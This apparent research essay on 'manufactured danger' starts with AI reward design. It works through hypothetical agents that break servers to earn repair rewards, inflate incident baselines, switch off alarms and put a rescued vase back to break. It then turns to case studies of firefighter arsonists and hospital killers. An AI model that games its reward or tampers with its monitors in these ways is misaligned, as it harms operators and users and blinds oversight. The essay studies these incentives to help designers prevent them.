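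*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the guarantee can fail when a task ends after a limited time, because the end term no longer vanishes and depends on where the agent stops. For example, an agent could collect 9 points for repairing a server that its owners will scrap a minute later. The usual solution is to give every final state a potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this is necessary because shaping takes back each potential at the next step, and a final state has no next step. With this correction, both rows of the table total −10.

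Bahrpeyma's main concern is that the standard proof assumes a fixed Φ, while many current training systems revise their extra rewards during training. Suppose the designers raise the potential of a safe server from 10 to 15 while the server is down. An agent that caused the failure lost 10 and now receives 13.5 for the repair, worth 12.15 after discounting, for a net gain of 2.15. If the software uses the new figure for both terms of the formula, an agent that kept the server safe throughout gets −2.35, so sabotage again earns more than keeping the server safe. Later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, provided the software subtracts the potential a state had when the agent arrived there. The agent that kept the server safe then also gets 2.15.

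### Counting what did not happen

A company can count resolved incidents from its records, because each one has a start and an end. An averted incident leaves no record, so the company has to estimate how many were averted by subtracting the number of incidents it had from a baseline, the number it would have expected without the agent. The agent can raise this estimate by reducing the number of incidents, as the company wants, or by raising the baseline.

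The easiest baseline to use is the recent past. If a system had 20 incidents in January and 10 in February, the agent gets credit for averting 10. But if the usual number is 10, the agent may have caused the extra ones in January and simply stopped in February. If the scorer counts a bad month as zero, the agent can cause more incidents in March and get credit again for stopping in April. If a rise of 10 counts as −10 instead, the gains and losses cancel over time, much as the potentials do, because each month's count becomes the next month's baseline. The agent can then gain only from a bad first month, which the company can prevent by measuring that month before the agent starts work. Even then, the agent may get credit for a drop it didn't cause, because companies tend to bring in help after an unusually bad month, when incidents would often have fallen anyway.

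A risk forecast avoids relying on last month, but it gives the agent new things to manipulate. Suppose a forecasting program adds 0.2 expected incidents for every server that is almost out of disk space. An agent could fill the disks of 20 servers with temporary files, wait for the forecast to rise by 4, and then delete the files. It would appear to have averted four incidents. This is manufactured danger, even though no server failed, because the danger was real while the disks were full. If the agent had only altered the disk readings, it would have fabricated the danger.

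The third option is to compare the agent's system with similar systems that have no agent. This is usually harder to manipulate, since the agent may have no access to those systems. But if the agent can send difficult work to them, it can still distort the comparison. If its own system falls from 10 incidents to 8 while a similar system rises from 10 to 12, the agent appears to have averted four incidents, even though the total hasn't changed. An agent or its managers could also choose an unusually reliable system to look after. Assigning agents to systems at random prevents this, and a later section considers how to do it in live use.

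### Hiding incidents

Scoring the system's health requires no baseline and removes the reward for breaking things and then fixing them. However, the score usually relies on monitoring software, and the agent may be able to change what that software reports.

Suppose the agent earns 2 points for every step in which the monitor shows a healthy server and loses 1 point for every step it spends working. A fault appears that takes four steps to repair, during which the monitor shows a failure. Over ten steps, an agent that repairs the fault loses 4 points and then earns 12, for a total of 8. An agent that instead spends one step switching off the alarm ends with 19, even though customers still can't use the server.

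A score for resolved incidents gives the agent a reason to reveal faults, including some that nobody else would have noticed. A designer who replaces it with a health score may see fewer incidents, but can't tell from the record alone whether the agent has stopped causing them or started hiding them.

Amodei and colleagues saw the same problem in their cleaning robot. If its reward depends on an office free of messes, it might cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people so that they can't tell it about new ones. *AI Finds A Way* also describes a real example, from an early experiment in training from human judgments. People watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers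 solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes exploiting a badly chosen reward from "reward tampering". An agent that breaks servers so that it can be rewarded for repairing them is exploiting the reward. Tampering means interfering with the process that determines the reward, for example by altering the observations, the code or the human feedback. Switching off an alarm is tampering, which the designers have to prevent by protecting the alarm.

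Designers can also check the system's real condition periodically. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining easy, frequent measurements with a reliable inspection that takes more effort. Hiding a mess improves the easy measurement but not the inspection result, so an agent that learns from both has less reason to do it. They also suggest trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers plant and watch, such as an alarm that the agent could switch off but shouldn't. A capable agent might recognise the trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

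### Tracing the routes to the score

A designer would like to find such opportunities before training begins. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams. The designer draws the agent's decision, the score, and everything relevant in between, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. For an agent that looks after servers, the diagram might include these routes:

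- agent's actions → new incidents → resolved incidents → score
- agent's actions → baseline → averted incidents → score
- agent's actions → alarm → reported health → score

The paper defines an "instrumental control incentive", which exists when the agent's influence on a variable affects the agent's score, separately from the decision's other effects. Everitt and colleagues proved that this incentive can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. They also proved that for any such path, some set of numerical relationships would create the incentive.

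In one of their examples, a program recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks. Its choices affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the program may gain by making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. They propose rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, but choosing posts the user already wants still does.

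A company could protect a baseline in the same way, by finalising its risk forecast before the agent starts work and using data the agent can't alter. In a test, it could reward the agent only for repairing seeded faults, so that breaking something else earns nothing. But an agent that could recognise the seeded faults would have no reason to repair any others.

These diagrams are better at ruling incentives out than at showing how bad they are. A score based on true server health also creates a path through new incidents, but with that score the agent gains by preventing them. The diagram shows that incidents affect the score, but working out whether the agent gains from more or fewer of them takes arithmetic like that in the server example. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and that the designer must already know what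 affects what. A designer who doesn't realise that the agent can edit the alarm settings will leave out the arrow from the agent's actions to those settings.

A related paper, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), applies similar reasoning to intention. It proposes that an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps the agent achieve its goal. This more precisely distinguishes an agent that breaks a server for the repair bonus from one that breaks it through clumsiness.

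### Agents that undo their own rescue

Another way to prevent damage is to penalize the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this can make an agent undo the rescue it has just carried out.

Their penalty depends on the difference between the actual world and a baseline, and they compared several ways of choosing the baseline and measuring the difference. In one small simulated world, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent has 20 steps and earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. When the baseline was the world as it would have been without the agent's actions, the agent learned under five of the eight versions of the penalty to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

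The agent does this because the vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a change. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for every step in which the two worlds differ. Keeping the vase safe for all 20 steps earns 50 − 20 = 30 points. Putting it back after three steps earns 50 − 3 = 47. Unlike the night guard, the agent restores the danger to avoid a penalty rather than to earn a second reward, but the owner has still rewarded a rescue and lost the vase.

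Using the starting state as the baseline solved this problem, since the vase was intact at the start. But it created a new problem in another simulated world, where the belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With some versions of the penalty, the agent learned to take the sushi away, because letting the customer eat it would have changed the world from its starting state.

The method that worked in both worlds compared each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent had already done. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the new baseline includes a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The comparison has to look ahead, because a vase that the agent has just put on the belt has not broken yet. The tests used tiny grids and a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened otherwise, so they demonstrate the incentives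 but not a method ready for a company's servers.

Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment means a crash. If its actions are compared with that crash, the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. An incident-response agent could create this situation by taking over so much routine maintenance that the servers would fail without it. It would then seem to avert a disaster every day, compared with a baseline that it had made worse.

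A side-effect penalty would not necessarily stop the original loop either. If breaking the server carried a penalty of 5, the agent's net reward from each round would fall from 8 to 3, and it would carry on. Some of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested apply only to changes the agent can't reverse. An agent that breaks servers to earn a repair bonus chooses faults it can repair, so these penalties would not apply to the fault itself, although they could still apply to any data lost while the server was down.

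## Firefighters who set fires: case records and counts

Firefighters can easily meet all four conditions for manufacturing danger. Anyone with a match can start a fire, people admire those who put fires out, flames tend to destroy the evidence, and few chiefs investigate small fires, such as a burnt rubbish bin. It is hard to find out how many firefighters set fires.

From 2001 to 2004, a New South Wales police team called Strikeforce Tronto investigated about 1,500 suspicious fires and charged 50 people. Eleven of them were volunteer firefighters in the state's Rural Fire Service, which had 69,000 members, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Firefighter arson* (2005).

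### Rare among firefighters, common among those caught

Firefighters therefore made up 22% of the people charged, but police charged only about one member in 6,300. The other 39 people came from the rest of the state, which had more than six million residents, a rate of fewer than one in 150,000. A volunteer firefighter was over 20 times as likely as another resident to be charged.

Part of that gap may come from whom police suspect. Mayers, in *Understanding the firefighter arsonist*, writes that police investigating a series of fires often check a department's keenest members first. If police look harder at firefighters, they will catch a larger share of the firefighters who set fires than of other arsonists. Rural volunteers also live closer to the bush than most people in Sydney do.

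The figures also don't mean that firefighters lit 22% of the fires. The 50 people would have had to light an average of 30 fires each to account for all 1,500, so the police probably never found out who lit most of the fires.

The United States has no official count of firefighters who set fires. According to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Firefighter Arson* (2003), none of the three national sources of arson data records whether the arsonist was a firefighter. In 1994 the National Volunteer Fire Council surveyed fire officials in every state, got 85% of its questionnaires back, and found that most states had no accurate figures either.

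NVFC's current web page, *Firefighter Arson*, puts the national total at "likely over 100 arrests per year" among more than a million firefighters, or roughly one in 10,000. The council infers this from media reports, so the figure omits arrests the media didn't cover, as well as firefighters whose departments suspected them and quietly pushed them out. Frankel's *Why Do Some Firefighters Start Fires?* reports that this happens in some places. But a count of arson arrests can also include crimes that have nothing to do with rescue. In 2000 a Memphis firefighter confessed to killing his wife and setting fire to their home, and investigators thought he lit the fire to hide the murder.

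Some states have published figures, usually after a year with many cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Firefighters Who Turn Firestarters* (1995) gives several, and a Louisiana official told Insurance Journal (2007) that the state had made more than a dozen arrests in the previous year, mostly of volunteers. Years with few cases get less attention, so these figures can't be averaged into a national rate.

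| Place and period | Firefighters | Out of | How the count arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, 2001–04 | 11 charged | 69,000 members | One police team's suspicious fires |
| United States, yearly | Over 100 arrested | More than 1 million | Inferred from media reports |
| New York State, 1993 | 35 arrested | Not given | State arrests in a bad year |
| Delaware, two years to about 1993 | 14 arrested | Not given | Arrests that led to a training course |
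| South Carolina, 1994 | 47 arrested | Not given | State arrests in a bad year |
| FBI study, early 1990s | 75 offenders, 182 fires | No denominator | Cases from fire investigators |

There seems to be no national total of firefighters who set fires in 2025 or 2026, only reports of individual cases. In June 2026, ABC11 reported that a Pennsylvania volunteer was accused of setting fires and then responding to them with his company (*Volunteer firefighter arrested for allegedly setting fires*, 2026). In October, Texas investigators charged a firefighter with 16 counts of arson (Nicol, *Moore, TX, Firefighter Charged with Setting Multiple Blazes*, 2026). Both reports describe charges, not convictions.

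### The FBI's 75 offenders

The FBI figures come from Timothy Huff, an analyst who studied 25 cases in seven US states and one Canadian province. According to Knowt's *Chapter 22 Notes*, a weak source written by an anonymous student, Huff surveyed fire investigators and then interviewed them about the cases they reported. Frankel instead describes interviews with 66 jailed arsonists. If the notes are right, the motives in the study are largely what investigators believed, not what the offenders said.

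Such a sample can't give a rate, because it leaves out every case that investigators didn't solve or didn't report. It also includes no innocent firefighters for comparison.

According to the notes, 16 cases involved one person and nine involved a group. That leaves 59 of the 75 offenders in the nine groups, an average of six to seven in each. The Fire Administration says the FBI found that most firefighter arsonists worked alone, but only 16 of the 75 did, though they account for most of the cases. Matthew Hinds-Aldrich, a fire science professor who led a 2011 NVFC report on the problem, found that most of his cases involved at least two firefighters from the same department. A chief therefore can't assume that colleagues will report a firefighter who lights fires, since they may be helping him.

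### Excitement, praise and the damage they expected

In the student's notes, excitement is the main motive in eight of the 16 lone cases and eight of the nine group cases. Profit and revenge are less common. The Australian Institute of Criminology also thought that most firefighter arsonists wanted excitement or attention and a few wanted money.

Boredom is often part of the motive. Volunteers may train for hundreds of hours and then wait months for a serious fire. In St. Tammany Parish, Louisiana, investigators arrested nine firefighters over several forest fires and the burning of eight abandoned houses. They said the men lit the fires out of boredom, went back to their stations and waited for the call. Seven of them pleaded guilty. Hinds-Aldrich told Frankel that many offenders think they are helping their colleagues by giving them practice and a bit of fun.

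Excitement does not fit the definition of manufactured danger well, because someone who enjoys driving a fire engine with the siren on gets his reward from the fire itself, even if nobody thanks him. Praise is more clearly a reward for rescue. A lieutenant in Smithtown, New York, pleaded guilty to setting three fires in abandoned buildings and told the judge he wanted to impress people by being first to answer the alarm.

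In 1998, a former volunteer firefighter near Chattanooga, Tennessee, wanted to rejoin the fire department, but the chief resisted. He and six others planned to burn down a vacant house so that he could report the fire and win back the chief's confidence. The fire trapped him inside while he was lighting it, and he died. Six men later pleaded guilty to their part in the scheme.

Most firefighter arsonists seem to expect little damage. They tend to begin with grass, rubbish or empty buildings, which suggests they care somewhat about the harm but underestimate it. On Long Island, a 19-year-old who had been a junior firefighter burned a building he thought was vacant, and two people inside died. In Missouri in 2001, a volunteer firefighter died when his tanker overturned on the way to a barn fire. A volunteer from another department confessed to police that he lit the fire, and prosecutors charged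 him with murder.

### The squad near Ragusa

The fullest account of firefighters accused of setting fires for money comes from Santa Croce Camerina, a town in the Sicilian province of Ragusa. On 7 August 2017 the Italian state police announced an investigation of 15 volunteers who served on the same shift at the town's fire station. The volunteers were paid only when they went out on a call, at about €10 an hour according to the news agency ANSA.

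The fire service itself noticed inconsistencies in the squad's call-out forms, and the provincial fire command told police about them in May 2015. The squad had gone out 120 times, compared with about 40 times for others at the station. Some volunteers resented this, while others wanted to join the squad to earn more.

This was a rate comparison, which checks whether emergencies are more frequent around one person or team than around comparable ones. It was fairly good because the squads worked from the same station, but it couldn't show how the extra calls arose. The police alleged three methods. Some volunteers phoned in false reports, often of stray animals, which could have wandered off before anyone arrived and didn't require water. Relatives and friends made other false calls. The third method was setting fire to bins and open land, usually with fireworks. Only the fires were manufactured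 danger, and the published figures don't show how many of the 120 calls were for these fires.

The hourly rate also rewarded the squad for slow work. The police pointed out that a larger fire took longer to put out, and that the volunteers couldn't control how far the wind would carry it.

Detectives checked phone records and found that some volunteers had used their own mobiles, and that in other cases the same number appeared under different callers' names. The police then put GPS trackers on the fire engines and the suspects' cars. Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa*, a shorter statement, says the trackers placed the squad leader's car where fires started, a few minutes before the emergency calls. The police also tapped the suspects' phones and recorded them talking at the police station while they waited for questioning. One said, in translation, "they know everything, they know we set fire."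 According to the police, almost all of them then admitted their part.

All 15 were under investigation for defrauding the state, and some also for arson. Prosecutors asked the judge to impose pre-trial restrictions on all of them. The judge found serious evidence against all 15 but put only the squad leader under house arrest, reasoning that the others' alleged offences were two years old and that only he still posed a danger. No verdict appears to have been published. The recordings and admissions make the police account credible, but it still presents only one side of the case.

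Some coverage exaggerated the case. Emergency Live's *Handcuffs for the Chief of Volunteer Fire Fighters of Ragusa* linked the squad to the wildfires then burning in Sicily, although the police dated the squad's fires to between 2013 and 2015.

Antonio Brizzi, head of the firefighters' union CONAPO, blamed the payment rule. In Adnkronos' *Incendi* (2017), he objected that volunteers received the same hourly pay as career firefighters and earned more when call-outs increased. His union represents career firefighters and had its own reasons to dislike paid volunteers, but he was right that the rule gave volunteers a financial incentive to want more call-outs.

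A press cutting circulated by CONAPO (2017) describes a volunteer near Pavia, in northern Italy, who admitted setting fires. Prosecutors also accused him of fraud because he had collected his modest pay for attending them. The fraud charge doesn't prove that money was his motive, because a firefighter who lit fires purely for excitement would collect the same pay and could face the same charge.

### Fires for wages in American forests

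Some American fire companies pay volunteers $5 to $10 for each alarm, but the national forests pay more and hire extra crews when fires are frequent. James King, a seasonal firefighter for the US Forest Service in California, once asked a colleague what he should do if a fire started in front of their station, and one started there nine days later. King pleaded guilty in 2001 to setting two other fires in the Cleveland National Forest. He said he lit one for "a little extra pay" and reportedly lit the other to see how fast it would spread. He got 30 months in prison and had to repay $101,747. In Oregon, a former Forest Service worker received a three-year sentence in 2000 for fires that investigators said she set to earn overtime.

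The damage can far exceed the wages a firefighter hopes to earn. In 2002 prosecutors alleged that a part-time firefighter had started Arizona's Rodeo fire in the hope of earning $8 an hour fighting it. The fire merged with another, burned more than 465,000 acres and destroyed at least 423 homes.

People outside the fire service can also have an incentive to set fires. Stories of unemployed men setting forest fires to get hired on fire crews go back to the Great Depression. The Los Angeles Times' *Concern Over Arson-for-Profit Heats Up During Fire Season* returned to the subject in the 1990s, when limits on logging had put thousands out of work in the Pacific Northwest and northern California. Investigators suspected this motive in several fires but said they had not confirmed any cases in recent years. In one 5,600-acre fire in California, an officer inferred arson because he had ruled out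 lightning, children and cigarettes, then guessed that the motive was economic.

The lack of confirmed cases isn't conclusive. One Forest Service agent thought that arsonists who want money plan more carefully than those who want a thrill, and so are more likely to escape. If he was right, financial motives are less common among caught offenders than among all offenders. However, the same argument could explain away any lack of evidence, so it can't support a particular estimate. A retired Forest Service administrator guessed that firefighters deliberately start 10 to 20 wildfires a year, out of about 116,000 from all causes.

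### John Orr, the arson investigator

John Orr, a fire captain and well-known arson investigator in Glendale, California, set fires himself. Because his job was to work out how fires had started, he was well placed to mislead other people about the ones he set.

Investigators identified Orr from a fingerprint on a partly burned incendiary device, which they recovered after a fire at a craft shop. They matched the fingerprint to him by searching almost 1.2 million prints. The police then watched him and told his supervisors that he was a suspect. Officials believe they might never have caught him without the fingerprint.

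Orr received 30 years in prison for three fires he set while driving home from an arson investigators' conference in Fresno. He then confessed to three more. A later jury convicted him of setting a fire at a home-improvement store that killed four people, including a two-year-old boy. The jury split eight to four over whether to recommend execution, and prosecutors accepted a life sentence.

Orr had also written a novel about a firefighter who sets fires because he craves attention and wants to feel important. The character is fictional, so the novel does not establish Orr's own motive. Orr was certainly an arsonist, but it is less clear that he expected a reward for solving or putting out the fires he set. As a Glendale captain, he presumably would not have investigated the fires on the road from Fresno.

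### Testing the "hero" profile

South Carolina's Forestry Commission and the FBI each drew up a profile of the firefighter arsonist in the 1990s. The FBI apparently based its profile on Huff's 25 cases, and South Carolina probably used its own arrests, which included at least 33 volunteers by 1993. Both profiles described a white man between 17 and his mid-twenties, with an unhappy childhood, a poorly paid job and trouble getting on with people. The FBI's also listed alcoholism, depression and, reflecting the prejudices of the time, homosexuality.

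In May 1994 South Carolina officials asked every fire station to post an expanded description of firefighter arsonists. It added a "firefighter-of-the-year" type who is always in the right place at the right time, so the description now covered a department's star members as well as its misfits.

Officers in South Carolina and at the FBI called the profiles remarkably accurate for most known cases, which is unsurprising because they had built the profiles from known cases. To find out whether a profile helps predict who will set fires, researchers would also need to know how many firefighters who don't set fires fit it.

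Suppose a profile fits 80% of arsonists and 10% of other firefighters, percentages that are invented but generous. In a service of a million people with 100 arsonists, it would fit 80 arsonists and 99,990 innocent people, or about 1,250 innocent people for every arsonist. With 1,000 arsonists, more than 99% of the people it fit would still be innocent.

Firefighters who set fires can be hard to identify. After police arrested a 19-year-old volunteer firefighter in Missouri in 2013, the county fire marshal said the volunteer would have been one of the last people suspected. Frankel reports that researchers spent several years trying and failing to identify likely arsonists before they joined a fire department.

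### What fire services do about it

Many services still check recruits' criminal records. South Carolina requires all firefighters to register with the state and pass a background check, and bars anyone with an arson conviction. Mayers points out that the check can't identify arsonists who were never caught or never convicted. The International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Arsonists Among Us* also says that most firefighter arsonists began setting fires only after joining, so even a perfect record check would have let them in.

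Other fire services lecture recruits on arson and its penalties. Delaware began its course in 1993, and New York adapted it. On Long Island, the head of the county arson squad asked a class whether anyone had come to set fires, so he could take their names.

Arrests in South Carolina fell from 47 in 1994 to 30 in 1995 and three in 1996, but it is hard to know how much the state's awareness programme contributed without figures from similar states that did no training. The Fire Administration reports that people hailed the programme as an outstanding success. However, the first fall came before the statewide teleconference of 1996, after which arson investigators began offering the training to any department that asked. The earlier arrests had also removed dozens of offenders and given the rest a reason to stop.

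The fire chiefs' association also recommends finding the cause of every fire, including small ones, and then checking where and when fires cluster and who attended them. Huff's study suggests that a rise in small fires is a warning sign, though according to the student's notes such a rise appeared in only 38% of cases. Near Chattanooga, the chief thought the fatal house fire was an isolated incident, but the state's records showed that his department had attended five suspicious fires in vacant buildings or lots in about the previous two years, all within a mile of the station.

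These reviews have helped to expose offenders, as near Ragusa, but nobody seems to have measured how often they lead to an offender or how often they cast suspicion on an innocent crew. A firefighter who volunteers for every shift will attend more fires than his colleagues even if he set none of them. A later section covers the statistics of such clusters.

Brizzi wanted to remove the incentive by making volunteers' work entirely unpaid. A less drastic change would be to pay them for their hours on duty, whether or not there is a fire. Under either rule, the Ragusa squad would have had no money to gain from an extra call, but changing the pay would not deter volunteers who light fires because they are bored. A later section covers the effects of changing payments and a Portuguese study of firefighter numbers and ignitions.

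## Hospital staff who caused the emergencies they treated

Hospital staff have easy access to drugs, and few colleagues suspect a crime when a very sick patient's heart stops. *Serial Murder by Healthcare Professionals* (Yorker, Kizer and colleagues, 2006) used epidemiological studies, toxicology evidence and court transcripts to compile 90 prosecutions of health workers between 1970 and 2006 for serially killing patients.

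The 90 defendants were prosecuted in 20 countries, 40% of them in the United States, according to The Hospitalist's *Heinous Crimes* (2007). Nursing staff made up 86% of the defendants and doctors 12%, though hospitals employ far more nurses than doctors. Courts had convicted 54 of the defendants. Their murder convictions covered 317 deaths, but the study attributed 2,113 suspicious deaths to the same people.

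Beatrice Yorker, a professor of nursing and criminal justice, later told A&E, an American television network, that the count since 1970 had passed 151. Nobody knows how many cases never reach a court. A&E cites research estimating 35 such killings a year in the United States. In Popular Science's *Killers in the ICU* (2009), the criminologist Kenna Quinet put the figure at 500 to 1,000.

### How many wanted to be rescuers

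Yorker and colleagues had too little information to analyse motives systematically, so their series can't show what share of the killers wanted to rescue anyone. From confessions and case studies, they listed several motives, including the excitement of trying to revive patients the killer had injected, and others unrelated to rescue, such as sadistic satisfaction and kickbacks from funeral parlours.

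A count is possible for a smaller series of cases. In *Serial murder in medical clinics and care homes*, Beine (2022) studied the court files of all 12 completed cases from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which involved 17 killers and 205 confirmed victims. This section sorts the cases by the main motive Beine gives.

| Main motive | Killers | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and power, by causing emergencies | 1 | 87 |
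| Recognition and power, by killing directly | 4 | 4 |
| Compassion, according to the killer | 8 | 84 |
| Unclear | 4 | 30 |

Only one of the 17 killers caused emergencies, the German nurse Niels Högel, whom Beine calls Mr T, but his victims were 42% of the total. If the police had never caught him, both shares would be zero. Beine adds that killers of this kind are a small group internationally too.

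The four people in the second row wanted recognition or power and simply killed their victims, so a craving for recognition doesn't establish a rescue motive.

Beine took the motives from court judgments and from trials he watched. Psychiatrists had examined all 17 killers. The evidence gave little support to claims of compassion. Courts found that only three killings were at the victim's request, and some victims were recovering and about to go home. Beine concludes that these killers were relieving their own distress.

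His account of their personalities deserves more caution. He writes that all 17 had marked insecurity and pronounced narcissistic traits, but in his table he lists nothing psychologically abnormal for three of the four Austrian nursing assistants.

### Niels Högel at Oldenburg

In June 1999, Högel joined the cardiac intensive care unit at Klinikum Oldenburg, a hospital in north-west Germany. From February 2000, he gave patients unprescribed drugs that brought them close to death, then tried to revive them. He later said that he needed the thrill and wanted attention. Beine reports that colleagues' admiration was like a "charging station" for Högel's self-esteem.

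Colleagues liked Högel, and he was always where there was the most work. Intensive care staff usually handle emergencies calmly, but one witness said Högel behaved as if he were on a football pitch. Twelve years after Högel left, the hospital's managing director said in a speech that Högel had pushed himself to the front and seemed addicted to recognition (Tenzer, 2014, *Stellungnahme*).

In August 2001 the ward held a meeting about its unusually high number of resuscitations and deaths. Högel attended, then reported sick for three weeks because he feared his colleagues had found him out, according to the medical website DocCheck. That November he murdered three more patients within ten days.

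The hospital moved him to anaesthesia nursing in December 2001. All the murders the court later found he committed at Oldenburg took place before the move. Tenzer pointed out that anaesthesia nurses are not alone with patients. The hospital also reviewed 16 resuscitations during operations from that period and found no sign of interference. The transfer therefore seems to have stopped the killings for a while by removing the opportunity, although nobody had told the police.

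Complaints about him continued. In September 2002, after an unexplained incident in the recovery room, managers told him they wanted to end his employment and relieved him of his duties. An outside expert later judged that incident unremarkable. In October the managers gave him a reference, and by mid-December he had left for a job at Klinikum Delmenhorst, another hospital in the region.

### What the first hospital knew

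Although the hospital he spoke for faced claims from bereaved families, Tenzer admitted that staff had looked into abnormal blood results at the start of resuscitations, and that some whispered that resuscitations increased wherever Högel worked. A few, he said, were convinced that something was wrong. The managers of the time believed they needed watertight proof before they could act, which Tenzer called a mistake in hindsight. He said the hospital was, in the end, "glad that he [Högel] was gone".

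According to the court files that Beine read, the managing director at the time thought it "almost impossible" that Högel had caused the emergencies by accident, but he asked the staff's representatives to keep the matter secret and to encourage Högel to leave. A nurse saw Högel inject something into a patient who needed resuscitation soon afterwards. She reported it to her ward manager, who told her that she would have to live with it.

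The reference described Högel's work as conscientious and independent. Tenzer conceded that the hospital should not have issued it in that form, but said the hospital could not have mentioned unproven crimes and that a lower grade would not have survived a legal challenge under German employment law at the time. He accepted that the reference could have described how Högel behaved in emergencies. The managers could have called the police regardless of the law on references. By letting him go quietly, they removed the danger from their own wards, but patients at another hospital were harmed.

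Tenzer also said that the ward's death rate had stayed within its normal range. Many colleagues remembered resuscitations becoming rarer after Högel left, but according to the hospital's figures they had neither risen while he was there nor fallen afterwards. If those figures are right, what the staff later learned about Högel may have influenced their memories. But the August meeting shows that the suspicion existed at the time.

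A steady number of deaths does not rule out murder, either. The court found that Högel murdered 31 patients at Oldenburg in about 22 months, or between one and two a month, which normal variation in an intensive care unit's deaths could hide. Even an outside specialist who knew what to look for missed many of the murders. The hospital gave him the files of 56 patients who had died on the unit while Högel was on duty, and one later case. He first identified 12 suspicious deaths, a figure that Klinikum Oldenburg (2016) later put at 16. He found none in 2000, the year the murders began.

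### Delmenhorst and the verdicts

Oldenburg's pharmacy also supplied Delmenhorst and sent the hospital a monthly list of the drugs it had used. According to Tenzer, the pharmacy's figures led to an explicit warning to Delmenhorst's drug committee in spring 2004 that the hospital was using much more of one drug. The committee noticed that staff kept placing special orders for the drug, so on 13 April it made the drug easier to order by listing it as a standard item.

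Högel murdered 54 patients at Delmenhorst. His first conviction, in 2008, was for an attempted murder on 22 June 2005. A later court found that he had killed another patient two days after that attempt. A second judgment followed in 2015. On 6 June 2019 the regional court in Oldenburg convicted him of 85 murders across the two hospitals and sentenced him to life in prison. It found another 15 charges unproven. Beine's total of 87 apparently includes deaths from the earlier judgments.

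The real number of Högel's victims may be nearer 200, according to the legal scholar Thomas Hillenkamp in *Serientötungen im Krankenhaus*. The exact number will probably never be known, because more than 130 of the patients who died in Högel's care were cremated, leaving nothing to test.

Beine estimates that Högel was arrested 45 months after the first suspicions inside the hospital and killed 60 people in that time. Across all 12 series, at least 90 people died after colleagues had begun to suspect the killer.

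### His superiors on trial

In February 2022 seven of Högel's former superiors went on trial. Four were from Oldenburg, including the managing director and the nursing director, and three were from Delmenhorst. The charges covered only eight of his crimes: the last three murders at Oldenburg and five attacks from his final weeks at Delmenhorst. Prosecutors thought they could not prove that his superiors had known enough before those last weeks.

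Hillenkamp, writing before the verdict, explained that the court could convict only for intent because too much time had passed to punish negligence. The judges had to be convinced that each defendant had actually thought further deaths possible and had accepted the risk. Proof that any sensible manager would have seen what Högel was doing was not enough. Hillenkamp found it hard to believe that experienced staff had never considered the possibility, but he acknowledged that people can fail to see something they find unthinkable.

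The court acquitted all seven in October 2022.

No one was tried for giving Högel the good reference. Prosecutors tried to charge three people from Oldenburg with a part in the later killings at Delmenhorst, but the courts refused to open the case. Reporting Högel to the police would have caused a scandal and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas helping him move to another hospital brought no criminal penalty.

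Prosecutors also looked into staff testimony at Högel's own trial. Klinikum Oldenburg's *Zu den Ermittlungsverfahren wegen des Verdachts des Meineids gegen Zeugen* (2019) confirmed that prosecutors were investigating five current or former employees, four for suspected perjury and one for suspected false testimony not given under oath.

### Frédéric Péchier

Frédéric Péchier worked as an anaesthetist at two private clinics in Besançon, in eastern France. In 2017 investigators began to examine a series of cardiac arrests during operations on patients whom doctors had considered low-risk. One patient, a four-year-old, survived two cardiac arrests during a routine tonsil operation. After seven years, two investigating judges sent Péchier to trial with a 369-page summary of the charges.

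On 18 December 2025, after 15 weeks of hearings, the court convicted him of poisoning 30 patients between 2008 and 2017, 12 of whom died. It sentenced him to life in prison, with a minimum of 22 years, and permanently banned him from practising medicine. The court had to decide each of the 30 cases separately, which took three days, according to Euronews' *French anaesthetist sentenced to life in prison for poisoning 30 patients*. Deciding cases separately gives some protection against convicting someone just because many emergencies happened around him.

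*French court jails doctor for life for poisoning 30 patients, killing 12* (Bouvier and Schnaebele, 2025) reports that Sandra Simard survived a cardiac arrest during back surgery at the age of 36, and that the fluid used in her treatment contained 100 times the normally prescribed dose of one substance. This was strong physical evidence that the fluid was dangerous, and such a dose is hard to explain as bad luck, but prosecutors still had to prove who was responsible.

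During the investigation, Péchier blamed most of the poisonings on his colleagues' medical errors, and one of his lawyers called the file, as it then stood, a case "without proof", as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. At the trial, he accepted that someone had been poisoning patients at one of the clinics but said it wasn't him, and he still denies all the allegations against him.

Péchier has appealed, so the conviction is not final. In June 2026 a court in Lyon refused his second request for release, partly because of the risk that he would pressure witnesses. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La justice rejette la remise en liberté de l'ex-anesthésiste Frédéric Péchier* says the appeal trial is expected to begin in Lyon in September 2027.

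### Reading a hero into the story

Prosecutors said that Péchier poisoned other doctors' patients to "psychologically hurt" colleagues he was in conflict with, and to feed a thirst for power. On that account, a patient's death would have served him at least as well as a rescue. Even if he is guilty, his crimes would then not be manufactured danger, because he expected no reward for ending the emergencies. He could easily be taken for a failed hero because he knew how to resuscitate people, a colleague described him as a very good doctor with an "oversized ego", and 18 of the 30 patients survived.

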